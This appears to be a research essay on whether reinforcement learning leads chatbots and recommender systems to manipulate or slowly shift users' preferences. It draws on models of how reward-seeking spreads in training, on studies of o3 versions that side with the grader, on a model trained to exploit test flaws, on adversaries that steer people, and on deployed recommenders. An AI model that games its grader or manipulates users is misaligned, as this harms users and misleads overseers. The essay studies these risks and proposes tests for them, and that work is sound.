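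Variety helps because reward-seeking can be useful in every environment, while many ordinary skills are useful in only one. Suppose that each additional environment adds a tenth as much to the spread of reward-seeking in all the others, and that ordinary skills don't carry over at all. With $N$ environments, the limit becomes $2\times(1+0.1(N-1))$. Reward-seeking that starts at 1% then needs about 500 environments to take over, and at 0.1% it needs about 5,000. *Physics of RL* also finds that training has to be more varied when reward-seeking starts out rarer. In its fuller model, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when the starting probability and the number of environments are both on logarithmic scales.

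The result depends on the generous assumptions that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not improve the reward-seeking approach, an assumption its author calls probably quite unrealistic. A commenter objected that if reward-seeking relies on ordinary skill in each environment, a learner might gain more from improving that skill than from doing the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires.

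In December 2026, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on different training setups and models. They argue that such measurements would help test explanations of why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

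There is also direct evidence that training can increase reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style while users, or the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Comparing the copies' coding styles showed whose preference the model followed.

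Later versions increasingly sided with the grader. The differences stayed comparatively small when the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against an invented law. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version's behavior depended much more than the early version's on whether the documents had described graders as rewarding honesty or completion at any cost. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. The difference in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

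So a model can learn to act on a belief about what earns reward, even one it got from reading rather than from trial and error. If a chatbot believed that its grader rewarded long-term engagement, it might look for ways to increase engagement without first having found one by chance. But Højmark and colleagues tested coding style and honesty, and their models only had to choose between two simple options. Working out a months-long influence strategy would be much harder.

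Episode length also matters, because a model that seeks reward for its current conversation has no reason to plan for what the user wants next month. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that widely useful patterns may gain an advantage because training reinforces them in many situations, but that reasoning may gradually disappear if it never makes a difference during training. If each training episode is a single conversation, planning for a user's future preferences is reasoning of this second kind. A model could still extend its aims beyond the episode, but the reward would not have taught it to do so.

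### Learning about one person during use

Adapting to a particular person requires learning after training, without changing the weights. In 2016, researchers at Berkeley and OpenAI showed how to train an agent to do this with a method called RL². The agent, a network with memory, practices on many randomly drawn tasks, such as sets of slot machines with unknown payout rates. It plays several episodes of each task in a row and remembers its earlier actions and rewards. Training maximizes the total reward across these episodes, so the best policy uses the early ones to learn about the task and the later ones to earn more reward from what it learned.

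*Algorithm distillation*, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2022, gets a similar result by imitation. They recorded an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm's attempts as it learned many tasks, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to predict the next action from a long stretch of this history. To predict well, the transformer had to reproduce the improvement. It then improved on new tasks as its own attempts accumulated in its context.

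If the same kind of training used people instead of slot machines, it could produce a model that finds out what persuades each new user. Weis and colleagues' agents already adapted to each opponent in this way, and Liu and colleagues' persuader learned to ask about a person's concerns first. Such habits can spread beyond the tasks used in training. Reflection AI trained its model on tasks in which simulated users did not give all the necessary information at once, so that it would learn to ask for it. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations, and the company had to add penalties to stop it.

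Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, explains that an agent that cannot observe everything can still act optimally if it keeps a *belief state*, a set of probabilities for what the hidden facts might be, along with a model of how its actions change things. Nayebi also describes a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that an agent must contain a model of how its environment works if it performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks. That proof covers environments the agent can observe completely, but a chatbot cannot observe everything about a person. A chatbot can also do well at many short tasks without knowing how people change over a year.

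Adaptation can turn a net loss from influence into a net gain. In the earlier illustration, influencing a person lowers reward by 0.5 and adds 1.0 later only if that person is susceptible. One person in five is susceptible, so influencing everyone loses 0.3 per person on average. Suppose a model can use the conversation to identify 80% of susceptible people, while wrongly picking 10% of the others. Out of 100 people, it influences 24, of whom 16 are susceptible. The total gain is $16\times0.5-8\times0.5=4$, compared with a loss of 30 from influencing everyone.

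Training still has to discover that this selective policy produces a gain. Among the people the model picks, the average gain is 0.17 against noise of 10, so a direct comparison takes about 28,800 of them per option. The model picks 24 of every 100 users, so the comparison needs about 240,000 users in total, which a large platform has. A single conversation can show which approach a person responds to, and this is easier with language than with clicks because someone who dislikes pressure may say so. But the conversation contains almost no information about what changing that person will be worth months later.

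### What memory across sessions adds

A chatbot that forgets each conversation has to learn about the person again every time. If it keeps notes, it can build on what worked last week and continue a series of influencing steps. It can also see some later results. If a user mentions in June that they bought the course the chatbot recommended in March, its context can include both the recommendation and the purchase.

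But one person provides very little data on small effects. In the illustration, a lasting shift adds 0.01 to the reward in each later session, against noise of 1. The chatbot would need about 80,000 sessions before the shift and 80,000 after it to detect this from a single user. At one session a day, that takes more than 400 years. It could detect a change of 0.5 per session with 32 sessions on each side, or about two months of data. A chatbot with memory can therefore learn which approaches have large, quick effects on someone, but not whether a slight change in their tastes is increasing the reward.

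General knowledge could fill part of the gap. A model could infer without 80,000 sessions that keen fans watch more than casual viewers. It could act on that inference and use its memory of the person only to choose how. Someone would still have to measure whether the plan works, as they would when building a simulator. A company could measure this across many users and put the result in the model's instructions, but then the model would not have discovered the strategy.

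Adding memory also doesn't by itself make the training objective cover a longer period. In RL², the agent learned to use its memory across episodes because its objective covered all of them. A chatbot that gets memory only after training on single conversations hasn't been trained to use it across conversations.

### Training for honesty

A model that knows how to influence people may not be disposed to do it, and companies also train models against manipulation. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations to strengthen traits such as truthfulness, fairness and *corrigibility* (willingness to accept correction), and studied whether the benefits spread beyond the training topics. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) report in *Beneficial Trait RL* that the benefits did spread. In their own replication with an open 20-billion-parameter model, 100 updates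 improved these traits in new subject areas, raised scores on other alignment tests and made the model harder to corrupt with prompts telling it to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. They attribute this mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

A model that starts out less inclined to manipulate does so less often, which gives later training fewer examples to reinforce. Prior training can therefore make influence harder to learn, even though prior knowledge can also make it easier by replacing exploration. How long this protection lasts depends on the rewards in later training. By the Price equation, a rare behavior that earns more reward than the alternatives still becomes more common whenever it appears. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the honesty of the late o3 version also depended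 heavily on what it believed its grader wanted.

A chatbot can shift a person's preferences without lying. For example, it could keep bringing up one hobby, or recommend a slightly more extreme channel each week, while saying only true things. Training for truthfulness would not discourage this unless the graders also looked at how the person changed over many conversations.

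## Evidence from people and deployed recommender systems

Several experiments have tested whether an agent trained with reinforcement learning can steer real people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an agent, which they call the adversary, against a user model because training directly on people would have taken too long. To build the model, they recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier ones. They then tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

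In the first task, participants chose between two squares 100 times. Each choice earned either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary was trained to make people choose one particular square. Before each choice, it set which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. The adversary had learned to assign the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen.

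This strategy depended on an accurate user model. An adversary trained against the network that modeled human choices steered that network to the target 76% of the time, compared with 58% for an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm and tested on the same network.

In the second task, people had to press a key for a common shape and not press it for a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and could not see anyone's responses. The 139 participants who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

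The third task, a trust game, comes closest to slow influence. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary could return any part of the tripled sum. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings learned to return a lot early on, which encouraged people to send more, and then to cut its repayments sharply, returning nothing in the last round. In a test with 209 people, it earned significantly more than random play. Another adversary was rewarded only after the tenth round, for making the two players' totals equal. In a test with 155 people, it narrowed the gap between them.

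Both versions therefore learned to give up money for a later payoff, and the strategy worked on people. But the payoff came within ten rounds, and each adversary could be trained over hundreds of thousands of runs on a user model built from 232 people's data. The participants' choices and expectations changed, but their goal of earning money presumably stayed the same. Each task took a single sitting, so the results don't show whether any effect lasted.

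People also differed in how easily an adversary could steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues modeled behavior in the same two kinds of task, choosing between options and holding back a response. They classified 36% of people as resistant and could partly predict susceptibility from behavior before the steering began (correlation −0.60).

### Influencing a partner without a simulator

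In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents only on recordings of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked* with each other. In this video game, two players cook and deliver soup. To make influence useful, the researchers changed the scoring so that people's ordinary habits became inefficient. For example, soup earned double if the human partner delivered it.

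The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner. In one test game, the partner put down an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used this strategy, but some players had put plates down by mistake and others had picked up nearby plates. The agent's value estimates linked these two steps into one strategy. An agent can therefore discover an influence strategy without ever trying it, if the data cover each step. Platform logs might allow the same kind of discovery, but over far longer sequences.

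Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games of 400 steps for each kitchen layout and training method. The agents trained with offline reinforcement learning scored higher than both the agents that imitated the recorded players and the agents that had practiced in a simulator.

Hong and colleagues also trained an agent to infer its partner's current strategy and change it. When all-tomato soup earned double, the agent blocked its partner's path to the onions and stopped once the partner went for tomatoes. Scores were higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but some of that rise would happen anyway, because players have to fill a pot and cook the soup before they can deliver it.

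A comparison with a scripted partner gives better evidence of influence. This partner fetched onions whatever the agent did, and all the training methods scored about the same with it. The agent's advantage with people therefore came from changing what they did. As in the trust game, people changed their strategy within a single session, and nothing suggests that their preferences changed.

### What deployed systems optimize

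*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti et al., 2018) describes a system that decided whether to send or drop each Facebook push notification. The system it replaced predicted immediate responses, such as clicks. The new one used deep Q-learning, with rewards for interactions and activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification sent. It estimated the long-term value of sending and of dropping, and sent the notification if the difference was large enough.

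A reward could take hours or days to arrive, so the engineers logged each decision and attached the reward later. They retrained the system every day on tens of millions of transitions and had it explore a little. In a live test, it performed about as well as the old system at first, then better as it learned from its own decisions. A related system for people who manage Facebook pages learned from several weeks of data and raised daily, weekly and monthly measures.

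Gauci and colleagues call the improvement from the push notification system significant, but they don't give its size or the discount factor. The comparison also changed both the horizon and the reward. A participant in the 2021 forum discussion of Freitas-Groff's question pointed out that a myopic system rewarded for the same activity might have done just as well.

Facebook's engineers had software to check whether a longer horizon could help at all. It tests whether the system's actions change anything in the user's record that in turn predicts reward. If they don't, no decision affects later rewards, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), reinforcement learning then adds nothing to ordinary prediction. A system can pass this check without being able to change preferences, because the part of the record it changes might just be how many notifications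 someone has already received that day.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Minmin Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy that YouTube trained to choose among millions of videos and tested in live experiments. The reward for each recommendation covered the user's activity over the next four to ten hours. The policy learned from logs of older recommenders' choices, which over-represented videos that those recommenders chose more often than the new policy would. To correct for this, the method multiplies the credit for each logged recommendation by the new policy's probability of making it, divided by the old recommender's probability of making it.

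A full correction for a sequence of actions multiplies these ratios together. If the new policy is 20% more likely to take each action, a ten-step sequence counts about 6 times as much, and a hundred-step sequence about 80 million times as much. A handful of user histories would then determine the estimate, so learning from old logs favors short horizons. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a newer system that applies the correction over several steps and optimizes a user's whole session.

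Another YouTube project compared longer-term and myopic recommendations more directly. Engineers added temporal-difference learning to the existing myopic models, reusing most of the software, and found significantly higher engagement in live tests than with myopic recommendations. This suggests that planning further ahead helped, but such planning can raise engagement without changing anyone's tastes.

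Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trained its recommender by rewarding it for shortening the time between a user's sessions. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) report that ordinary algorithms perform poorly at this goal because return visits are uncertain, biased and long delayed, and that it is hard to credit a return to any particular video. They scaled each user's return time by its predicted value to reduce the noise, and added rewards for immediate responses to make up for the delay. The system improved retention and increased the number of daily users, and Kuaishou launched it fully.

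The reward concerns long-term behavior, but it arrives within about a day for someone who opens the app daily. The added immediate rewards also make it hard to tell how much the policy learned from return visits alone.

### How small the gains are

Three live tests from 2026 measured retention. *SWIM* and *ConAlign* describe changes at Kuaishou, and *AIGQ* describes a system that suggests searches on the home page of the shopping site Taobao.

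| System | What it learned from | Live test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIM | Outcomes of whole sessions | 7 days, 5% of traffic | 0.048% in seven-day retention |
| ConAlign | Logs corrected for bias, to recover interests that the old system had missed | 10% of users | 0.069% in daily users |
| AIGQ | Clicks, with daily updates | 30 days | 3.73% in seven-day retention |

AIGQ replaced the whole system behind one feature, so its gain cannot be compared with the other two. But it shows that retention can rise when the reward is as immediate as a click, so better retention is weak evidence that a system has learned a long-term strategy.

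The Kuaishou results also qualify the earlier argument that a large platform can average away the noise. SWIM's test covered about 20 million daily users, yet the 95% interval for its gain ran from 0.01% to 0.09%. If a strategy had raised retention by only 0.01%, the gain would have been too small to distinguish from noise in that test. *ConAlign* says that retention is notoriously hard to improve, and that most changes to the algorithm have a negligible or negative effect on long-term engagement.

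In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest rewards its recommender for what users do after a recommendation. The company tested this for three to four weeks on 1.5% of its home feed traffic and tracked "successful sessions", an intermediate measure that correlates with how often people return. This measure gives an earlier signal than retention, but the correlation might not hold for a policy that has learned to produce successful sessions in a new way.

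### Selection by experiment

When a company chooses between versions of its recommender, it can select for effects beyond the learning algorithm's horizon, as population-based training can. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, most of them lasting two weeks or less. A company whose recommender has a learning horizon of a few hours may therefore still select for effects that appear within two weeks.

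This selection mostly misses slower effects. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, only a little over a quarter has appeared after two weeks. But the experts agreed that short tests usually show the correct direction of an effect. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

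Some of the exceptions involved effects that took months or years to appear:

- When Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications, people spent less time on the app at first and more after a year.
- Facebook removed some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. They were more active than other users after one month and less active after two years.
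- YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

In all three cases, restraint did better over the longer term, so a learner with a longer horizon might also have moved away from clickbait. But these experiments measured activity, and greater activity could reflect trust, habit or changed tastes.

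### Amazon's book ratings

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) used about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to look for evidence that a commercial recommender had made preferences harder to change. For each user and category, such as thrillers, Rystrøm calculated a preference score from the user's ratings and how well each book fit the category. A preference counted as changed when the score went from unusually high for that user to unusually low. The measure of difficulty, called Barrier-to-Exit, adds up the scores in between, so it is higher if someone keeps rating thrillers for longer before giving them up.

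After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the whole period. But the measure covers only about 50,000 of roughly 15 million users, those who rated more than 20 books and whose preferences changed in this way. It leaves out everyone who stopped reading thrillers without rating other books, and everyone who kept reading thrillers, including any people for whom recommendations had made change impossible.

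The early years also had few observations, which makes the trend less certain. Ratings record what people chose to review in public, not what Amazon recommended to them. Rystrøm concludes that the study does not provide a "smoking gun" for manipulation.

Even if the trend is real, recommendations may not have caused it. Amazon's catalog and customers also changed over those 20 years, and the data include no comparison group without recommendations. Sigerson and colleagues note that such data can be misleading. In Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment, standard methods of estimating long-term effects from observational data were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

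Even if Amazon's recommendations did cause the trend, they could have done so just by getting better at predicting current tastes. A thriller reader who sees more good thrillers will probably take longer to move on to other genres, even if the system isn't rewarded for keeping them there. A system that had learned to settle readers' tastes because settled readers buy more could produce the same ratings, so we can't tell from the data whether training selected for the shift or the shift was a side effect of better predictions.

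### Removing the later payoff

Retraining the system without the later payoff from influencing people could show whether its behavior depends on that payoff or on immediate clicks. A participant in the 2021 forum discussion proposed a version of this test, asking whether training would still produce a recommender that showed people as much extreme political content if that content did not make them more predictable. The participant guessed that it would, because such content also gets clicks right away.

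Hong and colleagues partly answered this kind of question by using a scripted partner. They showed how much a trained agent gains from influence, but they did not retrain the agent with a partner it couldn't influence. A company can't make its real users impossible to influence, but it can cut the connection between a recommendation and its later reward.

The company could train two copies of its recommender that receive the same kind of immediate reward. The first copy also receives each user's actual later rewards. For the second, the company replaces them with the later rewards of another user, chosen at random from those whose records looked the same at the time of the recommendation. If $r$ is the immediate reward, $G$ the total of later rewards, $s$ the user's record and $a$ the recommendation, the two copies learn to maximize

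$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a]+\mathbb{E}[G\mid s,a]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a]+\mathbb{E}[G\mid s].$$

In the second expression, the later rewards are the same on average for every recommendation, so they can't affect which one the copy learns to make. In the earlier illustration, influencing people loses 0.5 in reward now and gains 1.0 later, so with enough data the first copy would learn to do it and the second would learn to avoid it.

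If the copies made the same recommendations, that would suggest that any change in people's tastes was a side effect. If their recommendations differed, later rewards influenced the choice, but not necessarily because tastes changed. The first copy might have learned to avoid clickbait, or to introduce people to channels they would have liked all along.

The company would therefore also have to measure preferences outside the feed. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) shows one way to do this in simulation. The simulated users rated every item individually before they received any recommendations, so the researchers could see whether additional clicks went to items the users had liked from the start. Recommenders with higher click rates often got a smaller share of their clicks from those items.

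Real users could rate a sample of items before the experiment and again months later. A third group that gets random recommendations would show how tastes drift without a trained recommender, the baseline Carroll and colleagues use for natural change. To separate new tastes from new information, the company could introduce all the groups to the same channels at the end and then give everyone the same feed. Differences between the groups should then shrink if they came from not knowing about a channel, and last longer if they came from taste.

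If both the recommendations and users' tastes differed, another copy could make the test more specific. It would receive all the later rewards except the part that a user model attributes to changed tastes. The copy would still be rewarded for trust and discovery but not for shifting preferences, though the result would be only as reliable as the user model.

Each copy would need its own users, because a recommender trained on another copy's data could learn from that copy's effects on its users. The company would also have to train each version several times, since two runs of the same version may differ by chance, however many users each has. The test would probably have to last a year or more. Companies already compare objectives on live users, but for shorter periods. For example, *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a four-week experiment on the Wantedly Visit job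 platform that compared a policy focused on keeping users with one that maximized matches.

As an easier first check, a company could use existing logs to retrain its recommender offline, once with the usual discount factor and once with a factor of 0, keeping the reward the same. It could then compare what the two versions recommend to the same users. Horizon's logs already include the necessary data, including the probability of each action. But this check would miss strategies whose parts the old recommender never tried, and a difference between the two versions could have any of the innocent explanations above.

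If the copies did not differ, the learner might still have missed a reward that was available. To test for this, the company could, with users' consent, add a small bonus to the later rewards from people who take up a harmless interest, such as gardening, and see whether the recommender learns to encourage it. Varying the size and delay of the bonus would show how large and how soon a reward must be for the company's training process to discover it.
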